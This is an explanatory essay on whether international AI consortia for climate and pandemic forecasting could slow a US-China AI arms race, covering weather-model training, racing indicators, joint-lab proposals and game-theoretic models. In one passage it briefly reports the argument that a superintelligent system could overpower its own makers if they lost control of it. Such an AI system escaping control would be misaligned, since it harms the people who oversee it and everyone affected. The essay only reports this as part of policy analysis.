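# International research consortia on AI for climate and pandemics, and whether they slow an AI arms race

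## What is pooled, what a race is, and what would count as evidence

International research consortia on AI for climate and pandemics are groups of institutions from several countries that build forecasting models together. They share weather records, disease reports, supercomputers, software and sometimes staff. They aim to improve storm warnings, make climate projections cheaper and detect outbreaks earlier. Some policy writers argue that countries that work together on AI for shared problems will feel less need to race one another for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

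That hope combines the question of whether pooling changes where people build capable AI with the question of whether it makes rivals race less. The answers can differ, because a pool might help a new country build strong models and still leave the existing rivals as anxious as before, or more so.

### How an AI weather model is made

An AI weather model learns from past weather to predict future weather, whereas a conventional model solves the equations of physics step by step. The data come from observations by satellites, weather stations, aircraft, ships and balloons. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental forecasting centre, takes in around 800 million observations a day, according to its *Reanalysis* (2026).

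Even this many observations leave gaps, especially over the oceans and in the decades before satellites. Forecasters fill them with a reanalysis. They run a physics model over the past and keep correcting it towards what instruments recorded at the time, a procedure called data assimilation. The result is a continuous map of the atmosphere over many decades. ERA5, the European reanalysis which developers have used to train most current AI weather models, reaches back to 1940. Producing a reanalysis takes a lot of computing and time. For ERA5's successor, ERA6, ECMWF has divided the past into ten-year streams that run in parallel. Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, in *ERA6 reanalysis is in production*, expect each stream to take slightly more than a year.

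Training is small by comparison. The model receives the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours ahead. In the notation of Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, simplified for a six-hour step:

x̂(t + 6h) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − 6h))

Here x is the atmosphere on a global grid, the hat marks a prediction, and f is a neural network that predicts the change. Training adjusts the parameters of f until the predictions are close to the reanalysis. For a ten-day forecast, the model runs forty times in a row, using each output as the next input.

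ECMWF's own model, the AIFS, shows the scale of computing involved. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes training it on ERA5 for 1979–2022, then tuning it on more recent analyses so that it learned to cope with its own errors up to 72 hours ahead. The whole process took about three days on Leonardo, a European supercomputer. An earlier version, described in *AIFS* (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024), took about a week on 64 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which most AI runs). The version described in ECMWF's *AIFS ENS v2*, in daily use since May 2026, took about a week on 32 newer chips and produces 51 alternative forecasts four times a day.

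Running the finished model takes even less computing power. One GPU produces a ten-day forecast in about two and a half minutes, while a physics-based forecast uses roughly a thousand conventional processors.

But each forecast has to start from an accurate picture of today's atmosphere, which still comes from data assimilation with a physics model. ECMWF (2026) calls the high-resolution version of this step "extremely computationally demanding". In 2026 its engineers improved the assimilation and fed the better starting conditions to the AIFS, but the AI forecasts got significantly worse. Skill recovered only after they retrained the model on the new analyses. Beucler and colleagues write that AI "shifts, rather than removes, the need for dynamical modeling". Several groups are testing models that learn directly from observations, but ECMWF does not yet regard any standalone system of this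 kind as proven in operation.

Supercomputers are needed before training starts, and again every day to prepare the starting conditions for forecasts. A country that downloads ERA5 gets the results of years of supercomputer work for free.

### Why climate and epidemics are harder

A climate projection estimates how the statistics of weather shift as greenhouse gases, aerosols and land use change, and many of the conditions it covers have never occurred. Beucler and colleagues therefore think that learning these responses from observations alone looks infeasible. Even in weather forecasting, AI models can do worse than physics models on record-breaking extremes that were absent from their training data. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) makes a similar case about climate emulators, which are fast AI substitutes for full climate models, because developers train them on one window of data and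 then use them on a future that departs from it. An archive of past weather is therefore not enough for a climate consortium, which also needs simulations of possible futures and the supercomputers and modellers to produce them.

An epidemic forecast, unlike a storm forecast, can change the outcome it predicts, because people who hear that infections will double may stay at home. *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* calls this forecast feedback. Immunity and government policy also shift during an outbreak, so a pattern learned in March may no longer hold in June.

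The data are also poor. *Toward AI foundation models for epidemics* (Lau, Metcalf and colleagues, 2026) describes records in which some agencies use two-letter country codes and others use three-letter codes, and some report by date and others by week number. Epidemiology has no standard training set like those for language or image models, and nothing like ERA5. Some transfer between diseases seems possible. Several of the same researchers trained a model called CAPE on 17 diseases and could then adapt it to forecast COVID-19, which was not among them. But models from rich, well-measured countries often fail elsewhere, according to *Leveraging AI for infectious disease modelling and public health decision making* (Kraemer, Tornimbene and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a World Health Organization forum. An epidemic consortium with ample chips would still be short of comparable data.

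### Four kinds of pool, two access rules

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names the inputs to AI development as data, algorithms, compute (processing power, usually on specialised chips) and people. Institutions can pool any of these, so a pool can consist of data, software, compute or staff. Finished models are files of trained parameters and can be shared like software. A pool's members also choose whether to open it to everyone or keep it for themselves.

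The choice depends a good deal on what they are sharing. Anyone can copy a dataset or a program without depriving its owner, and once it is public the owner cannot take it back. Owners of chips can refuse access to them, and an hour of GPU time given to one team is unavailable to the others. Staff time is limited in the same way, although staff take what they learn home.

ECMWF uses both rules. Its training-ready copy of ERA5 is licensed for anyone to build on. Anemoi, the software it develops with national weather services, is open source. ECMWF has also opened its whole catalogue of real-time forecasts to the public, as Meteorological Technology International reported. But researchers have to request time on its GPUs.

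Whether a pool is open or members-only affects whether it could calm a rivalry. Lang and colleagues list two American companies, Google and NVIDIA, and one Chinese company, Huawei, among those that have built leading AI weather models. Such models are usually trained on ERA5. Companies can use an open dataset without joining anything, contributing data, or making promises about their other work. Members of a closed pool can set conditions and threaten exclusion, but the rival has to want to join and the existing members have to let it in.

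### Racing, and how to recognise it

Racing means speeding up AI development, or cutting safety work, for fear that a rival will get ahead. An AI arms race is racing between states that see AI as a source of military or strategic power. Both definitions depend on motive, so a laboratory that works fast because its product sells well is not racing in this sense.

Companies race as well, and *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains why. Safety work takes time, and if arriving first brings a lasting advantage, each company has a reason to skimp on it even when all of them would prefer to be careful. The race need not have an end point, since a company may simply want to stay ahead. But courts, regulators and customers can punish careless companies, while states face nothing comparable. An agreement that eases rivalry between two governments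 could leave their companies competing as hard as ever, and companies might agree on safety standards while their governments arm.

Some analysts doubt that "arms race" is the right term. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports the defence analyst Paul Scharre's objection that AI is a diffuse, general-purpose technology that nobody can count like missiles, and that military spending on it has grown far more slowly than spending in real arms races. Scharre sees something closer to an ordinary security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The paper also distinguishes reciprocal competition from parallel modernisation. Two armies that both buy drones are racing only if each buys because the other does; if they buy because drones have become cheap, they are modernising in parallel.

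Since nobody can observe motives directly, researchers have to rely on outward signs, and each sign has an innocent reading.

Sastry and colleagues report that governments are investing in domestic chip production and subsidising access to compute. Governments might do this for economic growth alone. A sudden jump in spending after a rival's announcement would be stronger evidence of a race than a large total.

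**Export controls** are harder to explain away as a sign of a race, because a government that forbids its own companies to sell chips to a rival gives up revenue to hold that rival back. The current evidence is mixed, however. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China and then repeatedly loosened the rules, for instance by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chips under certain conditions. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* takes the loosening as a sign that Washington has not consistently been racing (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

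They also see less secrecy in AI than in the nuclear arms race. But companies keep commercial secrets with or without an arms race, and successful state secrecy is hard to detect.

**Weakened safety commitments.** *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how politicians and industry leaders, especially in the United States but also in China, invoke an arms race to resist regulation. Such speeches are poor evidence that the speakers fear falling behind, because a company that dislikes rules has reason to mention China whatever it believes. It would be stronger evidence if a developer dropped a safety test and gave a rival's progress as the reason.

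**Military programmes.** *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how one country's autonomous weapons push others to match them quickly and cut corners on testing. Evidence of this would be a country shortening its trials after a rival deploys such weapons.

Rendall and colleagues think it is far from clear, on the evidence so far, that the United States and China are in a full race to superintelligence, though they warn that talk of a race could start one. If they are right, joint research has less to slow down. It would help mostly by preventing a race, which is even harder to detect than slowing one.

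### Three links

Joint work on climate or pandemics can slow an AI arms race only if three conditions hold. Rivals must take part in the pool. Taking part must change their beliefs about each other, their incentives, or where AI capability is located. That change must also reach frontier AI, rather than stay among meteorologists and epidemiologists. If, for illustration, each condition has a 60 per cent chance of holding once the ones before it hold, the chance that all three hold is about 22 per cent.

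*Participation* is the easiest link to check, using membership lists, budgets, data contributions and staff exchanges. Good evidence would be that American and Chinese institutions both contribute something they could withhold, and keep doing so when relations sour. The link fails if either country stays out or only downloads what others make. Even within weather science, open data do not end rivalry. The China Meteorological Administration released its first global reanalysis in 2023, and both it and NASA are now working towards reanalyses with a resolution of around five kilometres. ECMWF may well be right to call this "a healthy competition".

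*Effect* requires more than friendly meetings. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, large shared gains, small losses if the other side cheats, small gains from cheating, and large shared losses if everyone cheats. They were writing about companies, but the list also applies to states. Arms races between states often take the form of what *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) calls a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. A forecasting consortium could plausibly build trust and add shared gains, but it is harder to see how it would reduce the gains from cheating on frontier AI.

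The relevant evidence depends on which change is claimed. Evidence of changed beliefs would be internal assessments in which officials rate the rival as less threatening and cite the joint work. If those assessments stay the same after years of cooperation, the joint work has not changed beliefs. Incentives would have changed if a government gave up something it wanted in AI policy to keep its place in the pool. Changes in the location of capability are easier to study because natural experiments exist. When a dataset becomes free, researchers can compare institutions that have just gained access with institutions that already had it. If new model-builders appear only in the first group, pooling has moved some capability, but if both groups change at the same rate, something else is responsible.

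The claim is most open to doubt on *reach*. The current AIFS was trained on 32 chips, while large-scale AI development often takes thousands, and the people who run weather services do not decide what frontier laboratories do. Evidence for the claim would have to show a government or a developer slowing a training run, restoring a safety test or lifting a restriction. There would appear to be no link if the same countries deepened their scientific cooperation and sped up frontier development in the same years, with no sign that the cooperation had restrained the development.

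Even that pattern would not be conclusive, because nobody can observe the same years without the pool. If racing got worse, a defender of joint research could say it would have been worse still without the pool. If racing eased soon after a consortium formed, better relations between the governments might explain both. Researchers also cannot average over many cases, as they can with laboratories that gained access to a dataset, because the United States and China are a single case. They can study earlier rivalries whose archives have opened, and they can use formal models, which make the assumptions explicit but cannot show that they hold. For the present rivalry, about the best evidence researchers can hope for is a decision about frontier AI that required a sacrifice, made by people with a stake in the pool, and a record from the time that lists the pool among the reasons.

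## The arguments that joint research would slow an AI race

Policy writers have proposed joint AI research for several reasons, which only sometimes include slowing a race. Some want a concrete project on which allied governments can settle their differences over AI rules. Others want rivals to share the gains from AI, or the frontier models themselves. A proposal can therefore achieve its backers' aims without affecting a race.

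### Common ground

The Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies run the Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together government officials and experts from industry, universities and civil society. Brookings published the forum's progress report, *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021), in October 2021. The last of its fifteen recommendations is that governments agree on criteria and governance for large joint research projects on problems such as climate change or disease.

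Kerry and colleagues argue that debates about the ethics and risks of AI stay vague until officials have a particular use in front of them. A large joint project provides one. Because its members want results, they have a reason to settle practical disputes, such as how to share medical records lawfully. Settling these may then make it easier for them to agree on AI policy in general. Kerry and colleagues call this a "forcing function" and cite CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station as models.

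The report does not claim that this cooperation would slow a race. It comes closest when it warns that without cooperation governments will make "competitive and duplicative investments" in AI, which it treats as a waste of money. The differences it aims to settle are also between friendly governments, since the forum's seven members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The report describes China mainly as a "techno-authoritarian" regime whose uses of AI threaten human rights, although it favours Chinese participation in technical standards bodies under certain conditions.

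The follow-up paper, Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground* (2022), narrowed the plan. At a round table in February 2022, the forum considered climate change, public health, economic measurement and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let researchers analyse data without exposing the people in it. The paper recommends joint work on climate monitoring and the privacy technologies, but not on public health, one of the two original examples. Brookings says the forum has since expanded its work to AI sovereignty and international standards.

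The common-ground argument applies to an arms race only if it covers rivals. Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2026) extend it to them in *Moving beyond competition*. They suggest starting in fields where everyone gains and security worries are small, naming environmental monitoring, healthcare, agriculture, education and, more surprisingly, cybersecurity. Success there would build confidence, and governments could then try the same approach in harder fields. In time, AI might turn from a source of international tension into "a catalyst for productive cooperation".

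The paper's evidence is 714 policy documents on AI from four international organisations, published from 2016 to March 2024. The paper used ChatGPT to help sort the documents by theme, mapped the themes the organisations shared, and concluded that the four approaches complement each other. But 363 of the documents come from the OECD and 145 from NATO, together 71 per cent of the sample, and China belongs to neither organisation. One of the NATO documents even refers to "the most intense technological race" in recent history. Four organisations with different jobs can easily write compatible documents, so this compatibility is weak evidence that rival governments would work together.

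Turobov and colleagues could reply that governments do not need to agree on principles first, because working projects would produce that agreement. That may be right for healthcare, but they give no example of confidence spreading from healthcare or the environment to military or frontier AI. Their design also makes it harder for confidence to spread. They want countries to keep their autonomy in sensitive areas, which is sensible if the aim is to get rivals to join, but it lets a government join a climate project without changing anything about the AI work its rivals fear.

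### Mutual gain

In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, first published in *Foreign Policy* in December 2019, Alexander Pascal and Tim Hwang (2019) dispute a claim by Andrew Yang, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination, that the United States was losing an AI arms race to China. They argue that AI is a broad toolbox of methods, so it is unclear what "winning" would mean. They add that commercial and military uses of AI are growing while work on climate change, disaster response and pandemics lags behind, and that both countries would gain from leading a joint effort on these problems. They also argue that if Chinese and American researchers, engineers and companies worked together on AI while their governments discussed rules and standards, this could "help buffer" the competitive side of the relationship.

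They meant "buffer" modestly, and they still wanted the United States to outpace its rivals in military AI. They also thought that a government that believes it is in an arms race will be slower to share data and software, even for climate and pandemics. *Competition or Cooperation?*, a summary of their article, attributes to them the related point that a national agenda that puts warfare first tends to draw money away from civilian uses. If believing they are in a race keeps governments from sharing, a thriving consortium may be a result of calm relations and not their cause.

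The premise about weapons has held up worst. Pascal and Hwang expected AI to bring only incremental improvements to drones and other existing systems "for the foreseeable future", but by 2026 analysts who disagreed were easy to find. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that AI can greatly amplify a state's power, and that this is why the United States and China are spending so much on it. They also argue that American policy can try to deter China but cannot decide for it whether there will be peace. If they are right, a shared flood model would not reduce the motive to race.

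Babic and Wong (2026) object to picturing AI as a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards a cliff and the first to swerve loses. An AI company can shut people out of its models, as OpenAI has done with Chinese users, but one person's use of a model does not use it up. The Chinese company DeepSeek releases models that anyone can download and run. The United States and China could therefore both gain from AI.

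Every country can benefit from better forecasting models, since a good typhoon forecast for Shanghai takes nothing away from Florida. A military advantage, however, is worth having only because the other side lacks it. Countries can therefore share gains in forecasting and still compete as hard as before over frontier AI.

Some simple algebra shows when shared gains would change a government's choice. Suppose it expects a benefit R from racing and S from restraint, and the climate pool is worth B to it. If it receives B whatever it does at the frontier, it compares R + B with S + B. The pool cancels out. If it receives B only while it holds back, it compares R with S + B, and restraint wins when

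B > R − S

Open datasets such as ERA5 fall under the first comparison. The second would apply only if the members made access conditional. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) considers a bargain of this type, in which a joint body would offer its AI technology to countries that accept stricter regulation or limits on military AI.

Climate and disease data are poorly suited to such a bargain. B would have to exceed the value a government places on a lead in frontier AI, which may be high. The threat of exclusion is also hard to believe, because the common interest that makes these subjects attractive for joint work means exclusion would hurt both sides. A country that cut a rival out of outbreak surveillance would lose the rival's reports and be less prepared for the next epidemic. Mutual gain could still slow a race by changing what the two sides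 believe about each other, but Pascal and Hwang assert this effect without demonstrating it.

### A shared stake in the frontier

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor, propose pooling frontier AI itself. This would directly address the limited reach of consortia on climate and pandemics, but it would be much harder to bring about.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that the closer an AI race is, the less sense it makes for a country that fears domination to keep racing. They compare it to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent ten miles back, should probably run, but two runners who start level should call the race off if they can. Goldstein and Salib admit that a bigger lead in AI, unlike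 one in a footrace, might bring ever bigger rewards. In that case, though, the first small step ahead is worth the least, and the opponent can match it.

A few weeks later Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, set out what the two countries should do instead:

1. Disarmament would cost too much. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up frontier AI also gives up its medical, scientific and economic uses.
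2. Sharing is cheap. A model is software, so a leader that hands over a copy loses no use of it, and the laggard catches up at once.
3. A promise to share is not believable, because either side could keep a better model secret and hand over an inferior one.
4. The two governments should therefore jointly own the best AI laboratory in the world. As long as it stays the best, each knows that it has access to the frontier.

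The laboratory would merge a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one and receive both governments' AI investment. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running models roughly equally, because the best model is of little use to a country that can run only a few copies. The staff could take more time over safety because they would have no competitor to beat.

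Each side might still race in secret despite joint research. Goldstein and Salib reply that the most powerful systems will need very large computing sites, which are hard to hide, and that inspectors would need to focus only on the best models. They point to New START, the treaty under which the United States and Russia verified cuts in their nuclear arsenals, but concede that its verification arrangements have since broken down.

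The reply deals better with hidden data centres than with hidden ideas, because a developer that finds a much more efficient training method might overtake the joint laboratory without building anything an inspector could see. The joint laboratory also stays the best only if both governments commit their money and leading researchers to it, which they would do only if they had already decided not to race each other. The laboratory would help them keep such an agreement, but it cannot lead them to make one.

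The reasoning about the footrace also leads to a different conclusion for a country that is ahead. In March 2025 Goldstein and Salib judged the best public Chinese model to be a generation behind the best American one. The gap in chips was wider. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates for October 2025 that put American AI computing at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips and China's at 231,000. If the two countries pooled their computing and divided it equally, the United States would give up about 39 per cent of what it has. Goldstein and Salib propose an equal split only of the chips that run models, but the concession would still be lopsided. An American official who accepted their reasoning about the footrace might well conclude that the United States should keep racing.

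Plans for a "CERN for AI" are more numerous and less definite. European countries founded CERN in 1954 to share the cost of equipment that none of them could afford alone. Chatham House, the British policy institute, reports that advocates of an AI version include the scientist Gary Marcus, the investor and official Ian Hogarth and the computer scientist Holger Hoos. The advocates hope for safer AI, more public-interest research and less dependence on private companies. In some versions, the institution would study only safety, and would need its own data centres and special access to the companies' models.

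Whether such a laboratory could slow a race depends on what it is allowed to build. A safety laboratory would leave the most capable systems with the companies, and Chatham House warns that it might always be behind them. It could still make racing less dangerous, because every developer could use its methods. However, Ho and colleagues caution that moving safety researchers to a new institution could take them away from the companies developing the dangerous systems. They expect the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups to start such a project, and hope that other countries would join later.

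*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, with its members enforcing a moratorium on everyone else. If the plan worked, the ban would end the race, not the joint research. States that could agree on the ban and enforce it would have stopped racing even if the joint laboratory produced nothing.

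All these plans depend on cooperation between the United States and China. The two countries are home to most of the leading AI companies, but Chatham House says they are arguably in a "new cold war". Politics has also affected CERN, whose members suspended Russia's observer status after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Steering towards helpful capabilities

In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that some AI capabilities are dangerous, some are useful and harmless, and some help people cope with the dangers. He thinks an international project should restrict the dangerous ones and deliberately speed up the helpful ones. This is "differential" development, in which governments influence the order in which technologies arrive. Proposals for a joint frontier laboratory usually treat advanced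 AI as one thing, to be built together or not at all, which MacAskill thinks is a mistake.

He worries most about AI that can do AI research. Once AI can fully automate that research, he expects progress to become extremely fast, so a small lead could become a decisive advantage. He would therefore give the international project a monopoly only on training runs that both exceed a set amount of computation and aim at automating AI research or chip design, or at other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. Companies could keep building everything else. Governments would use grants, prizes and advance purchase commitments to encourage AI for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, education and the negotiation of agreements.

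MacAskill argues that countries outside the project would have less reason to race because they would get many advanced capabilities without building an AI industry of their own. They would also grow richer and have more to lose from upsetting the arrangement. He also thinks it is good for rivals to have some of the same capabilities. For example, if AI can find treaties that benefit both sides, each side gains when the other also uses it.

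He uses "forecasting" to mean strategic foresight, not weather prediction. His list includes neither climate models nor outbreak models, though both would fit its spirit. A weather model is also easy to place on his dividing line, since nobody can adapt a program that predicts pressure and temperature into one that does AI research.

General-purpose models are hard to classify. A reader of MacAskill's note objected that it would be difficult to draw a clear line around AI that can meaningfully do AI research. MacAskill acknowledges the difficulty and adds that outsiders might modify a permitted model until it can do prohibited things. He answers that the law forbids financial fraud without listing every form it can take. Very large training runs are so expensive that only a handful of companies could attempt them, and supervisors could be placed inside those companies. Violators could lose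 the right to train models or go to jail.

This is a fair answer about companies, but it does not apply to a rival government. Fraud law works because courts have power over the accused, but no court could jail the leaders of a state that secretly trained a model for AI research.

His claim about outsiders has a different weakness, which is that it assumes they want the benefits of AI and will be content to receive them from someone else. Abecassis and colleagues argue that a country that relies on foreign AI exposes itself to data theft, worse terms of trade and the loss of service in a dispute. They conclude that countries with access to AI but no control over it should enter the race and build frontier models themselves.

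### When allies pool

Two detailed plans for joint AI research are openly meant to strengthen one group of countries. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US Congress, called for a Multilateral AI Research Institute in its final report of March 2021. Zhang, Lawrence and colleagues set out a design for it in *Enhancing International Cooperation in AI Research* in 2022. The institute would be based at an American university. The National Science Foundation would be its main sponsor, and "like-minded allies and partners" would help fund and govern it. It would run its own laboratory, fellowships and workshops.

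Zhang and colleagues make a solid case that pooling resources improves research. Partners share fixed costs, and papers with authors in four or more countries are the most likely to be highly cited. They also want the institute to reinforce American leadership in AI and to show that technology built on democratic values can compete with the tools of authoritarian states. They do not suggest that the institute would reassure China. If it worked as they hope, the United States and its allies would move faster, and Chinese officials could reasonably take that as a reason to speed up too.

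The Oxford blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues proposes a different membership, made up of "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and a fair number of chips but too few resources to stay at the frontier alone. They would need each other because of the projected cost. A leading training run cost about $0.5 billion in 2025 and may cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the computing cluster for it may cost more than $20 billion. The blueprint lists resources these countries could draw on, including Europe's public supercomputers, five planned "gigafactories" with over 100,000 AI chips each, and the researchers they have lost. Of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

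Ho and colleagues offer an argument, which they label speculative, that a neutral coalition with advanced AI might calm a race between two rivals. States race because they fear what will happen if they come second. If the coalition also had advanced AI, the winner would dominate less and the loser would have somewhere to turn, so coming second would be less frightening. Ho and colleagues also raise an objection to this argument. The coalition could have this effect only if it had very powerful general-purpose systems, which are useful for attack as well as defence, and the risk of theft and misuse grows as more countries hold them. They suggest that the coalition might have to exclude states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends, but if it judges one of the two rivals to be such a state, that rival will not see it as neutral.

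The bridge powers are also far from able to provide such insurance. The blueprint estimates that the G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equivalent to 79,000 H100 chips in October 2025, about 7 per cent of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues hope to make up some of the difference with cheaper methods, as DeepSeek did. At first, they also plan to rely largely on American chips, which the United States could stop selling.

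They also don't present their partnership as a way to slow anyone down. They want its members to gain sovereignty, economic growth and stronger military capabilities, and they urge countries to act before the opportunity passes. Hurrying for fear of being left behind is racing, even when several countries do it together. Airbus, which they cite as a precedent, gave Boeing a permanent competitor. They hope for a "race-to-the-top", in which a responsible laboratory attracts scarce researchers and pushes other developers to behave better. That might improve safety at the frontier without slowing progress there.

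In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill considers how other democracies could persuade the United States to share control of AGI, which he defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. They could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" that would cut corners, race faster or sell its models to China. This threat would be persuasive only if a new competitor would make the race worse.

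MacAskill's preferred project would merge the democratic competitors. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. The other founders would be its closest intelligence partners (the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that the chip supply chain depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan is also part of that chain, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to improve the chance that China will take part. Members would stop training frontier models for AI research on their own. Fewer developers would then be racing, but they might not move more slowly, because the project would fund training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner because he wants the project to have a lead long enough to pause at dangerous moments.

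China could join later, but not as a founder. If it agreed to stop training frontier models, it would receive restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. If it refused, the members would shut it out of AI-related trade. This conditional bargain has much larger stakes than a climate pool could offer. China would have to trust a project in which the United States held most of the votes. MacAskill calls his support for the plan tentative and concedes that a project without China "could lead to racing or conflict".

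## What formal models and simulation games predict

A government deciding whether to race for frontier AI has to guess what its rival will do. Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on other people's choices, shows how much that guess affects which choice is best. It also separates two things a climate consortium might change: what a government gains by holding back, and how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back too.

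### A trust dilemma in numbers

Suppose two states each choose between restraint and racing without knowing what the other has chosen. The table gives one state's payoffs in arbitrary units. The other state faces the same table.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each state does best if both hold back but does better by racing than by holding back alone. It has two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. In either, neither state can do better by changing only its own choice.

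Let p be the probability, in one government's view, that its rival will hold back. Restraint is then worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which comes to 2 + p. Restraint pays when

4p ≥ 2 + p, that is, when p ≥ 2/3

A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will race, although it would prefer that nobody did.

Adding a joint climate project worth 0.5 to each state leaves the threshold at 2/3 if a state keeps the benefit even when it races, because the 0.5 appears on both sides of the inequality.

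If a state loses the benefit by racing, the comparison becomes

4p + 0.5 ≥ 2 + p, that is, p ≥ 1/2

and the government that was at 60 per cent now holds back. This assumes that the project carries on without the racing state. If either state's racing would end it for both, a restrained state keeps the 0.5 only when its rival also holds back, and the threshold falls only to 4/7, or about 57 per cent.

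Joint work could also raise p. Raising a government's estimate from 60 to 70 per cent would change its decision, but raising it from 20 to 40 per cent would not.

The easier a research consortium is to join, the less a rival's membership tells a government about whether that rival plans to race. Suppose that 90 per cent of states that mean to hold back would join a climate project, and so would 80 per cent of states that mean to race, because better forecasts are useful to them too. A government that sees a 60 per cent chance that its rival means to hold back should raise that estimate only to about 63 per cent when the rival joins. If joining were burdensome enough that only 45 per cent of racing states did so, while the 90 per cent figure stayed the same, the estimate should rise to 75 per cent.

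### Is an AI race a trust dilemma?

If the payoff from racing alone were 5 instead of 3, each state would do better by racing no matter what the other did. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust does not help because a state certain of its rival's restraint would still race. A climate benefit that depended on restraint could still change the game, but only if it were worth more than 1, the gain from racing alone.

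*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, is a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman start from the assumptions of those who favour racing, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and want above all to survive. They argue that, on these assumptions, racing is extremely dangerous even for the leader. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the project is finished. A system able to overwhelm great powers would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own government. A state that takes these dangers seriously would rather hold back, provided that its rival does too.

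Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for restraint against a racer. Restraint is then the better choice when p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They conclude that even very imperfect inspections could be good enough. But the threshold is this low because they set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10. The ranking of the four outcomes implies only that some threshold exists.

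Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same ranking from the other side. They begin with the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs one at a time:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advocates' view | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Add the catastrophic risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
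| Doubt that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Add the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leading state could dominate, because a trailing state could still steal its models, sabotage its data centres or catch up by copying, which is easier than inventing. With this change, a state does no better by racing alone than under mutual restraint, so it would hold back only if it were certain that its rival would too. The last row makes the game a trust dilemma, with a threshold of 1/3, although Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the numbers beyond their order.

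The last step therefore matters most, and it depends on cooperation on AI itself. The examples given include joint work on safety techniques, measures against misuse, and ways to verify and enforce agreements. Cooperation on weather and disease forecasting would not produce these gains.

Danger does not guarantee restraint either. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. Because it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it builds. They add that no realistic commitment between states can change the payoffs when survival is at stake. If they are right, making a climate project conditional on restraint would achieve very little. If the AI payoffs in the worked example are multiplied by 100 and the climate benefit stays at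 0.5, the threshold falls only from 66.7 to 66.5 per cent. A consortium would then have to work almost entirely by changing p.

### When knowledge of a rival is dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents the best-known early model of an AI race. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), players in this model skimp on safety when they know too much about a rival's progress, which makes a catastrophe more likely. This result counts against the intuition that governments would race less if they knew more about each other.

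In the model, several teams race to build a powerful AI system. Each has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's s is the probability that its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, everyone suffers a disaster. For each team, winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe victory by another team is worth 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

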